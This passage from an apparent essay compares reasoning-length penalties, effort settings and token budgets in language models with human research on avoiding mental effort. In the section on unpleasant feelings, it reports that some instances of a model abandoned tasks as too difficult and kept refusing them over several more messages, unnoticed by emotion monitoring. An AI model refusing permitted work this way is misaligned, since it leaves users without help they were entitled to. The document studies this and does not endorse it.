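The average length of answers from Aggarwal and Welleck's original version was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20–40% on other kinds of question. They then trained a version that treats the target as a maximum. A right answer exactly at the limit earns half the full reward, a shorter one earns more, and a wrong answer earns nothing. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean model trained with both rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Its developers trained it first to hit a length and then, more briefly, to stay below it.

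A hard limit puts no penalty on tokens until the model reaches it, then stops the output even if the model hasn't finished. In the worked example, a model that stops on its own at 1,000 tokens has a 68% chance of being right. If it was on course to use 1,790 tokens and a limit cuts it off at 1,000, it may not have given an answer yet, in which case it scores zero.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) separated failures caused by running out of tokens from ordinary mistakes. It tested 25 models on logic puzzles with a limit of 32,768 tokens for the question and response together. Many of the less efficient models finished their answers but got them wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were usually right when they finished, but they often ran out of tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75%, close to the 76% of OpenAI's o4-mini, while writing more than twice as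 much. The token limit lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, so the similar scores don't show that the two models were equally able.

Training can teach a model to finish within a token budget. At budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a method that cuts a trace short or inserts the word "Wait" to prolong it. During training, ThinkPrune, another method in the 2025 survey, cuts off and penalises responses that exceed a token limit, then tightens the limit in stages.

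### How an effort setting gets its meaning

By 2026, developers were combining a token penalty in training with an effort setting at run time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models with three modes: no thinking, high effort and maximum effort. A few months later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) described a numerical effort scale that the model learns through reinforcement learning. The developers penalize each reasoning token, up to a cap, and the penalty shrinks exponentially as the effort number rises. They impose no hard token budget.

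Like the worked example, the report's justification assumes that the benefit of each extra token decays exponentially. The best length then depends on the logarithm of the charge, so equal steps up the effort scale should add equal numbers of tokens. Suppose that every 25 points of effort halve λ in the worked example, with V at 1.

| Effort | λ | Best length | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
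| 25 | 0.0002 | 1,100 tokens | 70% |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 1,790 tokens | 80% |
| 75 | 0.00005 | 2,480 tokens | 85% |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 3,180 tokens | 87.5% |

Each step adds about 690 tokens and improves accuracy by less than the step before. The penalty falls to an eighth of its original size, but the trace becomes only 2.9 times as long. A modest change in length can therefore reflect a large change in the penalty.

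DeepSeek's measurements are broadly in line with this. Raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long on all eight reasoning benchmarks. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard maths problems, the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On a set of science questions where the model already did well, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points.

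The developers call the derivation a local approximation. An effort instruction may change the model's reasoning strategy directly, and extra tokens no longer increase the deduction once it reaches the cap. For example, with λ at 0.0001 and a cap of 0.3, the deduction stops growing at 3,000 tokens. Beyond that point, training favours any improvement in accuracy, however many tokens it takes.

The model's effort setting is included in its input text. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the text that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives when thinking is on. The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions for a conversation, begins with an effort number from 1 to 100 and a note that higher values mean more thorough reasoning.

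*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar combination of an effort input and a penalty proportional to length. At an effort setting of 512, the model solved 35% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, when training was 79% complete, and 41% when training ended. Performance therefore depends on training as well as on the effort setting.

On long tasks that involve tools, higher effort settings increase token use more reliably than they increase success. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-building tasks at each of three effort settings. Average reasoning per task rose from about 37,700 tokens at low effort to 138,200 at high and 189,200 at maximum, while the number of fully successful tasks went from 7 to 19 to 18. The difference between 19 and 18 is too small to be meaningful, but the extra 51,000 tokens per task at maximum effort clearly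 did not bring a large gain in fully successful tasks. Scores in DeepSeek's own coding tests also plateaued and dipped at intermediate settings.

In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 57 of 84 trials at maximum effort and 32 at its default effort. The researchers also raised the limit from 16,384 tokens per call to 393,216 for the maximum-effort trials, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the effort setting.

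### Why the size of the effect varies so much

Effort settings barely changed how much gpt-oss wrote on arithmetic. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, found a far larger effect in GPT-5, another OpenAI model. In their task, the player spends points to reveal some of the prize values hidden in a table, then chooses a basket of prizes. In the version that offered a default basket, the estimated monetary cost of GPT-5's reasoning rose nearly 30-fold from minimal to low effort, and about 100-fold or more from minimal to medium.

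Much of the contrast comes from the starting point, because a setting that allows very little reasoning makes later increases look large as ratios. At low effort, GPT-5 used only about 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step. Its token use rose a little over threefold between low and medium effort, which is close to the top of DeepSeek's range. The gpt-oss experiments had no minimal setting and started at low effort.

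The tasks also differ. Suppose that thinking about a sum reaches its limit 50 times as fast as in the worked example, so that p(L) = 0.9 − 0.6 × exp(−L/20). Cutting λ from 0.0002 to 0.000025 then raises the best length only from 100 tokens to about 140, whereas the same cut nearly tripled the best length for the slower problem. So we should expect a small effect on easy arithmetic even if the effort setting works as a price. This weakens Hu and Wang's conclusion that effort is only a ceiling.

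Some effort settings are ceilings, though. In Cherep and colleagues' study, low and medium effort meant budgets of 128 and 1,024 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,024 and 8,192 for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Claude reasoned for about the same length under both budgets, as would be expected if it rarely needed more than 1,024 tokens. Cherep and colleagues warn that the levels are not necessarily comparable across companies. "Low" may mean a penalty on tokens in one model and a cap in another.

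The price billed to users is further removed from the model, which has already written the tokens when the user pays for them and can't see the bill unless someone puts it in the prompt. At the same effort level, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much on the prize task with a default basket as without one, probably because it wrote more while evaluating the default. The price per token was the same. Kaiser and colleagues caution that token counts leave out much of the real expense, including energy and delay. The price can still affect length indirectly, because a user with a large bill may choose a lower effort setting and a developer may train the next model with a heavier penalty for length.

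### A habit from training or a cost at run time

A length penalty, like the one De Sabbata and colleagues used, applies only during training. When the finished model runs, λ is no longer deducted, and the model need not represent it internally. Someone who learned to pack light because airlines charged for luggage may still pack light for a train journey, where luggage is free. Similarly, the penalty can explain why a model uses fewer tokens even though it no longer applies.

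With GRPO, the size of λ affects the model only relative to V. Doubling both V and λ doubles every reward and the standard deviation that the algorithm divides by, so every advantage stays the same. With the same random choices, the two training runs would produce identical models, and there would be no answer to whether the resulting model has a token cost of 0.0001 or 0.0002.

On both the intrinsic and opportunity-cost accounts of human effort, a person bears the cost while thinking. People also have habits of stopping, and some may outlast the costs that produced them. But a person working through a tax return is also tired of it, or missing a film, at the time. A length penalty alone gives no reason to think that anything similar happens in a running model.

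An effort number in the prompt is a better candidate for a run-time cost, since the model reads it and it corresponded to a penalty during training. But the model may have learned only to write at a certain length after each number, without weighing tokens as a cost. The smooth increase in length across DeepSeek's settings fits either explanation.

To help distinguish a model that weighs accuracy against token use from one that follows habits tied to familiar effort numbers, researchers could state in the prompt a value for a correct answer and a price per token, in combinations that never appeared in training. If the model weighs the two, doubling the price should shorten its traces, and doubling both the price and the value should leave them unchanged. If it only follows learned habits, there is no reason to expect that pattern. A positive result would show that the model can use a stated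 price, but not that it applies one when the prompt mentions none.

To trace where a model's token cost comes from, researchers would need to look inside the model for a signal that counts against the expected benefit of continuing. A count of the tokens it has written would not be enough, because L1 needs something like that to hit its length target. If researchers artificially strengthened the signal, the model should stop sooner when the next step offers a small gain but still continue when the gain is large. The model's estimate of whether its current answer is right should not change. The effect should also appear across unrelated tasks with no effort number in the prompt. Otherwise, the signal might only reflect how the model reads an instruction.

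## Testing for an intrinsic cost of thinking

If mental effort has a cost of its own, people should avoid the harder of two tasks even when both pay the same, take equally long and carry the same risk of mistakes. Each condition rules out another explanation. For example, someone might skip hard problems to save time or avoid errors without minding the thinking itself.

### Two decks of cards

Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, designed the demand selection task to create these conditions. In their first experiment, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a coloured number. If the number was blue, participants said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, they said whether it was even. In one deck, the colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time, so participants could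 usually keep applying the same rule. In the other deck, it matched only 10% of the time. Nobody told the participants this, but they chose the deck with fewer rule switches 68% of the time.

The participants expected the session to last an hour however fast they worked, so they had no reason to think the easier deck would let them leave sooner. To check whether errors explained the preference, Kool and colleagues looked at the 14 people who made proportionally more mistakes on the easier deck, and found that they still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people said they hadn't noticed any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was, and they chose the easier one 71% of the time. Participants were therefore probably not just doing what they thought the experimenters wanted.

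These subgroups are small, but the avoidance reappeared with other kinds of demand.

| What made one option harder | Participants | Easier option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| More switching between two number rules | 43 | 68% |
| More switching between two letter rules | 24 | 64% |
| More switching between number rules, with new symbols in each run | 12 and 25 | 67% and 61% |
| Subtraction that needs a carry | 16 | 73% |

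The subtraction problems took about 2.0 seconds with a carry and 1.2 without, but each run lasted five minutes whatever the participant chose. Errors were slightly more common with a carry (7% compared with 5%). When Kool and colleagues counted only the choices made before the first error in each run, participants chose the easier option 62% of the time, lower than the rate across all choices but still reliably above half.

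A later study, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, found a similar rate of avoidance, 65%, among 811 people. Those with higher IQ scores avoided the demanding option slightly more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people avoided it mainly because they couldn't do it.

The size of the difference in demand seems to matter, and a small increase may not be enough to make people avoid the harder option. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* took each person's skill into account and had participants choose between two fairly similar levels of difficulty, first in a visual task and then in one that involved intercepting a moving target. Participants were close to indifferent overall, and some favoured the harder level.

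### Putting a price on effort

Choices between decks show which task people avoid, but not how much they would give up to avoid it. Westbrook, Kester and Braver (2013), in *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, measured this with effort discounting, a method for finding how much the effort a task requires lowers the value of its reward. After practising every level of the N-back letter-matching task, 25 younger and 25 older adults chose between repeating the 1-back for $1 and repeating a harder level for $2. The offer for the 1-back rose whenever a participant chose the harder level and fell whenever they chose the 1-back. Each adjustment was half the size of the previous one, so six choices were enough to approximate the offer at which the participant valued both options equally.

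For the 4-back, that offer averaged $0.98 among younger adults, so they would give up $1.02 to do the 1-back instead. Older adults would give up $1.60. Every level took the same time, and payment depended on keeping up the effort, not on accuracy. Accuracy fell at higher levels, but after controlling for accuracy and response time, Westbrook and colleagues found that each extra step in N still took about 13% off the full value of the reward for younger adults and 21% for older adults. Statistical control is weaker than making error rates equal, because people may fear failure more than their results justify.

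Vogel, Savelson and colleagues (2020), in *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, used painful heat on the forearm instead of money. They adjusted the speed of the N-back task and the temperatures to each participant, then had participants choose between the task and the heat at every combination of five levels of effort and five of pain. Either choice lasted 20 seconds. Participants chose the pain about 28% of the time, and did so more often as the N-back became harder. The 28% depends on which temperatures were on offer, so it doesn't measure how bad effort is in general. The way participants traded effort against pain is more informative. In the best-fitting model, the unpleasantness of effort was proportional to N squared, so a 4-back was four times as unpleasant as a 2-back.

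*Wagers for work* went further by testing which part of a demanding task people want compensation for. Before each round, 100 online participants named a fair wage for the coming task, between 1 and 5 points. If a random offer from the computer exceeded their figure, they did the task and received the offer. Otherwise, they did an easy task for 1 point. This rule gives people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who would work for 3 points but asks for 4 loses any offer in between, and someone who asks for 2 may have to work for less than 3.

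Participants asked for an average of 2.8 points for the 2-back, 2.4 for the 1-back, and 2.4 for a third task, which was to spot any letter that appeared three times in a row. The third task requires holding two items in memory, like the 2-back, but participants asked for only as many points as for the 1-back, so the amount people have to remember can't be the main cost. A model in which people wanted points only for updating their memory with new letters best described 78% of participants. A model based on interference from misleading letters in memory best described 10%, and models that included a cost for errors or button presses best described less than 3%.

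The result warrants some caution because these costs tended to rise together, and only the 2-back contained misleading letters. Only 100 of the 270 people who agreed to take part finished, so the sample probably leaves out many who find such tasks most costly.

These methods all find avoidance on average, but they may not measure the same trait in each person. *Is it cognitive effort you measure?* (Mækelæ, Klevjer and colleagues, 2023) compared demand selection, effort discounting and a set of reasoning problems in six studies with 663 participants. Scores on the three were almost unrelated, with every correlation below 0.1. People with better working memory also discounted rewards less, so effort discounting partly measures ability. The evidence that people tend to avoid demanding thought therefore doesn't show that each person has one effort cost that applies to every task.

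Avoidance could still reflect an opportunity cost, since hard thinking may tie up mental mechanisms needed for other things. In *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2013) argue for an intrinsic cost instead. Among 50 students, those who avoided the demanding option more were also less likely to wait for a larger payment (a correlation of −0.49) and reported weaker self-control in daily life (−0.38). If the cost of self-control were only the tempting reward a person gives up, there would be no reason to expect it to correlate with avoidance of a number task that involves no temptation. This is a good argument against that kind of opportunity cost, but not against the broader version that Kurzban and colleagues proposed.

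### Unpleasant feelings

An "intrinsic" cost could mean at least four things. Thinking might feel unpleasant, use up energy, interfere with other thinking, or require a person to depart from habit. More than one of these could be true, but each has different implications for a language model.

The choice of pain over the N-back is the most direct evidence that effort feels bad, but effort and pain affected decisions differently. Vogel and colleagues' participants chose the effort faster when the pain on offer was stronger, but they didn't choose the pain any faster when the N-back was harder. People also seem to prefer to postpone effort. In *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting*, participants received their payment a month later whatever they chose, and delaying the work raised a task's value only when the task was demanding.

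Whether a language model feels anything is an open question, but researchers can look for an internal state that plays a similar role to a feeling. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, called a system card, Anthropic tracked directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. In one run, a software tool returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to get around the fault. Activity along the "frustrated" direction peaked early, while activity along the "desperate" direction built up gradually.

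This differs from a human effort cost in two ways. Outward signs of negative emotion were rare in use (1–2% of cases) and occurred almost exclusively when the model was failing, whereas people avoid demanding tasks even when they can do them well. The state also didn't make the model stop, since it kept trying hundreds of times. Users did report that some instances of the model gave up on a task, called it too difficult, and refused to continue even after several more messages, but Anthropic's monitoring for apparent emotion didn't detect these cases. If giving up and apparent distress can occur separately, a "frustrated" signal alone doesn't establish an effort cost.

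### Energy

An older theory held that self-control depletes blood glucose. Christie and Schrater (2015), in *Cognitive cost as dynamic allocation of energetic resources*, point out that low blood glucose does impair thinking, but demanding tasks lower it far too little to have this effect. They propose that the limited resource is instead glycogen, a form of glucose stored in the brain's support cells. Hard thinking would draw on this reserve, and the brain would ration it over time. People who seem to dislike effort could then be sensibly saving glycogen for later.

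Some of their evidence comes from mouse nerves, which kept firing for up to 20 minutes without glucose while the glycogen beside them ran down. This shows that a reserve exists, but not that people sense it and plan around it when choosing between tasks.

In 2022, Antonius Wiehler and colleagues proposed another metabolic explanation. They suggested that glutamate, one of the brain's signalling chemicals, builds up in the lateral prefrontal cortex during hard thinking and makes further control more costly. They found higher glutamate levels after a day of demanding tasks than after a day of easier ones, but the build-up might cause fatigue or merely accompany it. Glutamate build-up is also unlikely to explain avoidance that starts early. In Kool and colleagues' letter experiment, a strong bias had developed by the third five-minute run. The experiment in *Wagers for work* lasted 37 minutes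 on average, and the costs stayed stable for 98 of the 100 participants. These metabolic theories may explain why people tire over an afternoon better than why they prefer the easier deck after ten minutes.

Running a language model also uses electricity and hardware time, but the model has no reserve that runs down as it works. Like the price per token, these expenses don't affect its choices unless someone states them in the prompt. Answering a question doesn't change its parameters, so after a million tax calculations it starts a new conversation in the same state as it started the first.

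Anything like fatigue would have to build up within a single run, where earlier text can affect later text. The gradual rise in "desperate" activity over 847 attempts is an example of such a build-up. A system that passes notes between runs could carry over a record of failed attempts and might stop sooner as a result, but it would be responding to information about the task rather than to exhaustion.

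### Interference between tasks

The cognitive scientists Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen attribute limits on mental control to tasks sharing representations, the patterns of brain activity that stand for things. Sharing helps learning, because what a person learns about colour words in one task is available in another. But two tasks that use the same representations can interfere with each other if they run at the same time. For example, naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green is hard because reading the word and naming the colour compete for the same response. Control prevents this interference by holding one task back, and the cost of control would reflect the need to do that.

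*Wagers for work* supports this theory less strongly than its "interference cost" may suggest, because the interference was between letters held in memory within one task. Musslick and Cohen are concerned with interference between tasks.

Whether two tasks can interfere in a language model depends on whether they share a conversation. A data centre can run many copies of a model at once, and a tax calculation in one conversation doesn't corrupt a translation in another because each copy processes only its own text. Within one conversation, two tasks could well interfere, since the model uses the same parameters and text for both. Researchers could test this by comparing the model's accuracy when it solves two problems together with its accuracy when it solves them separately. Lower accuracy on the combined problems would show only interference. That interference would count as an effort cost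 if the model also avoided such combinations after researchers had made the expected scores equal.

### Departing from habit

In Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, the cost of control is the cost of behaving differently from a default policy, meaning a set of probabilities for each action before the person takes the present goal into account. In a slightly more general form, the quantity to maximise is

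expected reward − λ × D(π, π₀)

Here π gives the probabilities with which the person actually chooses each action, and π₀ gives the default probabilities. λ sets the size of the charge. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities departs from another:

D(π, π₀) = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum runs over all available actions a. D is zero when the person follows the default exactly, and it grows fastest when they choose actions that the default makes rare. The best policy under this charge is a compromise:

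π(a) is proportional to π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / λ)

where r(a) is the reward for the action. Suppose a driver turns left towards the office 90% of the time. Today they have an errand to the right, and turning right is worth 2 points more. With λ at 1, the options compare as follows.

| Policy | Chance of turning right | Expected reward | Charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the default | 10% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
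| Best compromise | 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Always turn right | 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

The driver does best by turning right only 45% of the time, and would often end up at the office by mistake. Halving λ raises the best rate of turning right to 86%. The formula accounts for both slips of action and the apparent cost of avoiding them.

Planning is hard because the best action now depends on the best actions at every later step. Piray and Daw make the problem much easier to solve by assuming that later actions will stay fairly close to a default. In simulations on a tree of choices seven levels deep, this method came close to the best possible result. In their account, the cost of control is a by-product of that assumption, so control could appear costly without using up anything or feeling unpleasant.

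Developers commonly use the same expression to train language models by reinforcement learning. Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a fixed copy from before this training, and r is the reward for a response. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. Some developers omit the penalty when they train models to reason.

The two formulas have the same form, but the penalties apply at different times. In Piray and Daw's theory, a person works out a new compromise whenever the goal changes, and the penalty is part of that calculation. In a language model, the penalty applies only during training, as a length penalty does. The finished model can run without the fixed copy, which is needed to calculate the divergence.

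The penalty also doesn't consistently discourage thinking. The divergence for a whole response adds up over its tokens, so a model that departs from the fixed copy by an average of 0.01 per token accumulates 8 units over 800 tokens and 16 over 1,600, which discourages length. But if the fixed copy already reasons at length and gives a short answer only 1% of the time, always answering briefly would produce a divergence of at least ln(100), or about 4.6 units. The penalty would then favour long traces. Similarly, an accountant who always checks the figures twice would depart from habit by checking them once.

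A running model can still have trouble departing from a habit. Anthropic describes "answer thrashing" during training, in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, where Mythos Preview's reasoning pointed to one word or number but the model wrote another, recognised the mistake and repeated it. Anthropic suspects that memorised sequences are the cause. This resembles a driver who means to run an errand but turns towards the office out of habit. There is no sign that the model weighed the effort of resisting the habit and decided not to.

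### Models that choose between easy and hard tasks

The closest thing to a demand selection test on a model is an evaluation in Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave the model pairs of tasks that varied in difficulty, topic and likely impact, and told it to complete whichever it preferred. Over 75 rounds of comparison, each task gained or lost points depending on whether the model chose it, as in a chess rating system. Claude Opus 4 weakly preferred easier tasks. Its aversion to harm was much stronger, with 87.2% of harmful tasks rated below the option of doing nothing.

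The weak preference resembles human avoidance but could have other causes. Anthropic doesn't describe matching the easy and hard tasks for length or chance of failure, and the human experiments are informative because they do this. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the easier task because it is more likely to get it right. Training that favoured shorter responses could produce the same choice.

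The preference also reversed in a later model, Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave it choices among 3,600 tasks that another language model had rated for difficulty from 0 to 10. It tended to choose the harder ones, and its choices tracked difficulty more closely than those of any other model Anthropic tested. But the harder tasks were also more novel and complex (correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 with difficulty), so this is not clear evidence that the model seeks effort. When Anthropic reduced the task of inventing a language to writing a simple vocabulary list, the model chose it much less often. Anthropic reads the result as a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones.

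An outside assessment in the same system card suggests the opposite. Eleos AI Research, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems, tested two earlier versions of Mythos Preview. The models tended to name complex tasks when asked what they preferred, but they didn't choose them over simple ones. The two evaluations may differ because they used different model versions, tasks or measures of difficulty, so even the direction of the preference is uncertain. Neither result should be assumed to hold for newer models such as Claude Opus 5, the subject of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) from July.

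### A fair version of the test

A fair test would hide the difference in difficulty, as Kool and colleagues did. Within one conversation, the model would repeatedly choose between two neutral symbols and then do the task behind the one it chose. Both tasks would earn the same score and concern the same subject. Researchers would first adjust the tasks until the model was equally accurate on both, say 95%. They would also check that the harder task needs more thinking, by cutting reasoning traces short and seeing whether accuracy falls more on that task. The symbols would change between conversations so that a preference for one symbol couldn't be mistaken for avoidance of effort.

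The instructions should make clear that either choice is acceptable, because an instruction to be helpful can hide a model's tendency to avoid a task. Eleos found that Mythos Preview wrote upbeat corporate prose without protest when instructed to, but declined many of these tasks when told the user didn't mind whether they were done.

Researchers would need to separate difficulty from length. In one version of the test, both tasks would take the same number of tokens because the easier one would include routine copying. If the model still avoided the harder task, the cost would lie in something other than token count. In another version, the tasks would be equally easy, but one would require more copying. If the model avoided the longer task, that would suggest it treats length itself as a cost. This would be notable even if a length penalty in training was the original cause. Such penalties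 usually compare different attempts at the same question, so the model would have extended the penalty's effect to a choice between tasks, which it was never trained on.

Models tend to continue patterns in the text before them, so a few early choices of one symbol may lead to many more. Researchers should therefore treat each conversation as one observation, however many choices it contains. Even then, 200 conversations with one model are more like testing one person 200 times, with their memory erased after each session, than like testing 200 people.

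The hardest problem is that a model might choose the easier task only because it imitates the people in its training data, who complain about hard work and put it off. It could do this without any intrinsic cost of thinking. Later training can have the opposite effect by teaching the model to act like an assistant who enjoys a challenge. Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's expressions of uncertainty about its own experience partly to training data about its character. *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare*, a commentary on a related model, warns that the model answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. Watching what a model chooses is therefore a better test than asking it whether thinking is unpleasant.

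Neutral symbols reduce the problem, but the model may still recognise a task as one that people call hard. A better check would use tasks that are easier for people than for models, or the reverse. Wang's reanalysis suggests that some relational problems are easy for people but unusually hard for models, while alphabetising a long list is tedious for people but can take a model only a few tokens. If the model avoided the tasks people find hard, it would probably be imitating them. Avoiding the tasks on which it needs long traces would be much better evidence of an effort cost of its own, provided that it scored equally well on both kinds and nothing in the prompt referred to difficulty.

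## Testing for an opportunity cost of thinking

People may also avoid hard thinking because it keeps them from something better. On the opportunity-cost account, someone doing a tax return can't also plan a holiday properly. The planning they give up is part of the cost of doing the return, and feeling that cost pushes them to put less effort into it. Kurzban and colleagues offer this as an alternative to the idea that thinking depletes a physical resource. On their account, performance can fall during a long session simply because the work no longer compares well with the alternatives.

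The account predicts that people will give up sooner when they have better alternatives, even if the task stays the same. Suppose a taxpayer is checking deductions, and successive quarter-hours add an expected £10, £6, £3 and £1 to the refund. If their next-best activity is worth £2 per quarter-hour to them, they should stop after 45 minutes, because the fourth quarter-hour adds only £1. If a friend suggests something worth £4 per quarter-hour to them, they should stop after 30 minutes.

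This prediction does little to distinguish an opportunity cost from an intrinsic one, because someone who simply dislikes arithmetic would also leave earlier for a better evening. The two accounts differ more clearly when the alternatives are worthless. A person stuck in an empty waiting room gives up almost nothing by thinking hard, so effort should bother them little on the opportunity-cost account, while an intrinsic cost would remain. People do often take on demanding tasks when the only alternative is to do nothing, but boredom is itself unpleasant, so they may be accepting the intrinsic cost of effort to escape that of boredom.

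### When money comes in faster

In *The opportunity cost of time modulates cognitive effort*, Otto and Daw varied the value of participants' time while keeping the tasks the same. Participants had 15 or 20 minutes to complete as many trials as they could, and the reward for a correct answer drifted between 5 and 95 cents. In a session like this, the cost of a second is roughly what the participant has recently been earning per second. At 10 cents a second, thinking for an extra tenth of a second costs 1 cent, and at 20 cents a second it costs 2.

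The analyses of the three experiments included 32, 50 and 33 participants. In the first experiment, participants judged which of two squares contained more dots. In the second, they pressed a left or right key according to a circle's colour and had to ignore which side of the screen it was on. In the third, they reported either the colour or the pattern of a square, depending on its position. In all three, participants answered faster and made more mistakes when their average reward rate was high. The effect on speed was tiny. In the dots task, a rise of one standard deviation in the reward rate made responses about 4 milliseconds faster. The same rise had a larger effect on accuracy, lowering the odds of a correct answer by about 13%.

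Rushing doesn't fully explain the mistakes. In the circle task, accuracy on the harder trials was lower at high reward rates even after Otto and Daw controlled for response time. Kurzban and colleagues' theory concerns the use of mental control, whereas time has an opportunity cost whether or not a person is thinking hard. The loss of accuracy beyond what speed explains is therefore the more relevant result.

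It is less clear that participants were sensibly trading accuracy for speed. In the third task, slower answers were no more accurate than faster ones at a given reward rate, so participants could not have gained speed by accepting more mistakes. They still made more mistakes when the reward rate was high. Otto and Daw tentatively interpret this as a reflex that reduces effort whenever time is valuable, even when that doesn't help. They leave open how far such changes are strategic.

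The reward for the current trial also had no detectable effect in any experiment. A person weighing costs and benefits should work harder for 90 cents than for 10 if their average earnings are the same. Otto and Daw suggest that the effects of current reward and average earnings may have partly cancelled out, or that a number on the screen is a weaker signal than money already won. Either is possible, but the missing effect makes the strategic interpretation less convincing.

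Lin, Ristic and colleagues (2022) extended this work to measures of brain activity in *The Average Reward Rate Modulates Behavioral and Neural Indices of Effortful Control Allocation*. Embrey, Mason and colleagues tested the main predictions of opportunity-cost theories in *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs*, and found evidence that people avoid demanding tasks more because of the errors they make than because of the alternatives they give up. A test on models would therefore need to vary the alternatives while keeping error rates equal.

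### Thinking time in 12 million chess games

In online chess, each player has a clock that runs during their turns, and they lose if it reaches zero, so a minute spent thinking about one move is unavailable for later ones. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.5 million games from the website Lichess to see whether players spend that time where it helps most.

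The researchers estimated the benefit of thinking with Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. For each position, they found the move Stockfish ranked highest when searching one step ahead and the move it ranked highest when searching 15 steps ahead. The benefit is how much the second move improves the chance of winning over the first, as estimated by the deeper search. It is zero if both searches choose the same move, and large if, for example, the shallow search chooses to capture a pawn but the deeper search finds that the capture allows checkmate.

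Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, under all 11 time limits in the study. In games with 10 minutes per player, the average move took about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players.

Players can't know the benefit of thinking until they have thought, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look similarly good and a deeper search could change their order. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Even among positions where the deeper search didn't change the preferred move, players thought longer when it plausibly could have changed it.

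Most studies of this kind assume a cost of time, but Russek and colleagues measured it from the results of games. They calculated V(T, U), the proportion of players who went on to win with T seconds left and a position of strength U. Spending ΔT seconds therefore costs

V(T, U) − V(T − ΔT, U)

and a search that improves the position by ΔU is worthwhile if

V(T − ΔT, U + ΔU) ≥ V(T, U)

Suppose that dropping from 60 seconds left to 40 lowers a player's chance of winning from 50% to 44%. A 20-second search is worthwhile if it finds a better move that raises that chance by at least 6 percentage points.

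The measured cost rose faster than in proportion to the time spent, and it depended on how much time was left. Russek and colleagues compare it to a formula in which the cost is a × (ΔT/T)^b, with b greater than 1. The longest worthwhile search is then

ΔT = T × (ΔU/a)^(1/b)

If a = 1 and b = 2, a player with 300 seconds left should spend up to 60 seconds to gain 4 percentage points and up to 120 seconds to gain 16, so quadrupling the benefit only doubles the time worth spending. With 150 seconds left, both limits halve.

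Real players' thinking time also rose less than in proportion to the benefit, and it was longer in games with longer clocks. Russek and colleagues reproduced both patterns from the measured cost. The match is more impressive because they didn't fit the cost curve to players' thinking times. But to predict average thinking times, they had to assume how long a human search takes, so they multiplied Stockfish's search times by 20,000. The evidence therefore supports the shape of the relationship more than the predicted number of seconds. Russek and colleagues acknowledge that the shape could have other explanations, since response times in many tasks rise more and more slowly as the number of options or the difficulty increases.

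The effect of the time left on the clock fits an opportunity cost less well. Players were slowest in the middle of the range and faster at both ends, perhaps because they had learned their opening moves in advance. The measured cost implies that they should speed up steadily as their time runs down. The original length of the game also affected how long they thought, though it shouldn't matter once the time left, the position and the benefit of thinking are the same. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn how long to spend on each kind of position in a ten-minute game or a one-minute game, and reuse those habits.

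If so, even in this excellent natural experiment, the players' behavior falls somewhere between calculation and habit. The experiment provides strong evidence that people adapt their thinking to the value of time, but little evidence about whether thinking feels costly because of what it displaces. A player who loved analysis would have the same reason to move when the clock was running.

### A difficult book and a steep hill

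*When do we experience effort?* mainly challenges the claim that opportunity cost explains the feeling of effort, and it makes two objections. The first is that "cost" has to mean different things in different cases. Reading a difficult book might be worth 10 units to you when watching television is worth 5, and at first the reading feels effortful. If the book then becomes absorbing and its value rises to 15, the effort disappears, although television is still worth 5. The feeling seems to depend on the value of the alternative relative to the present activity. But if you are cycling up a steep hill to a party, the climb still feels effortful even if the party's value rises from 10 to 1,000, so in this case the feeling seems to depend on an absolute cost.

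The other objection is that many costs don't feel like effort. A child who watches television instead of doing homework risks a teacher's rebuke, but watching it takes no effort. Someone in a heated argument may know that almost anything else would be a better use of their time, yet continuing takes no effort and stopping does. *When do we experience effort?* proposes instead that we feel effort when we resist a signal that prompts us to act, such as fatigue, frustration or temptation.

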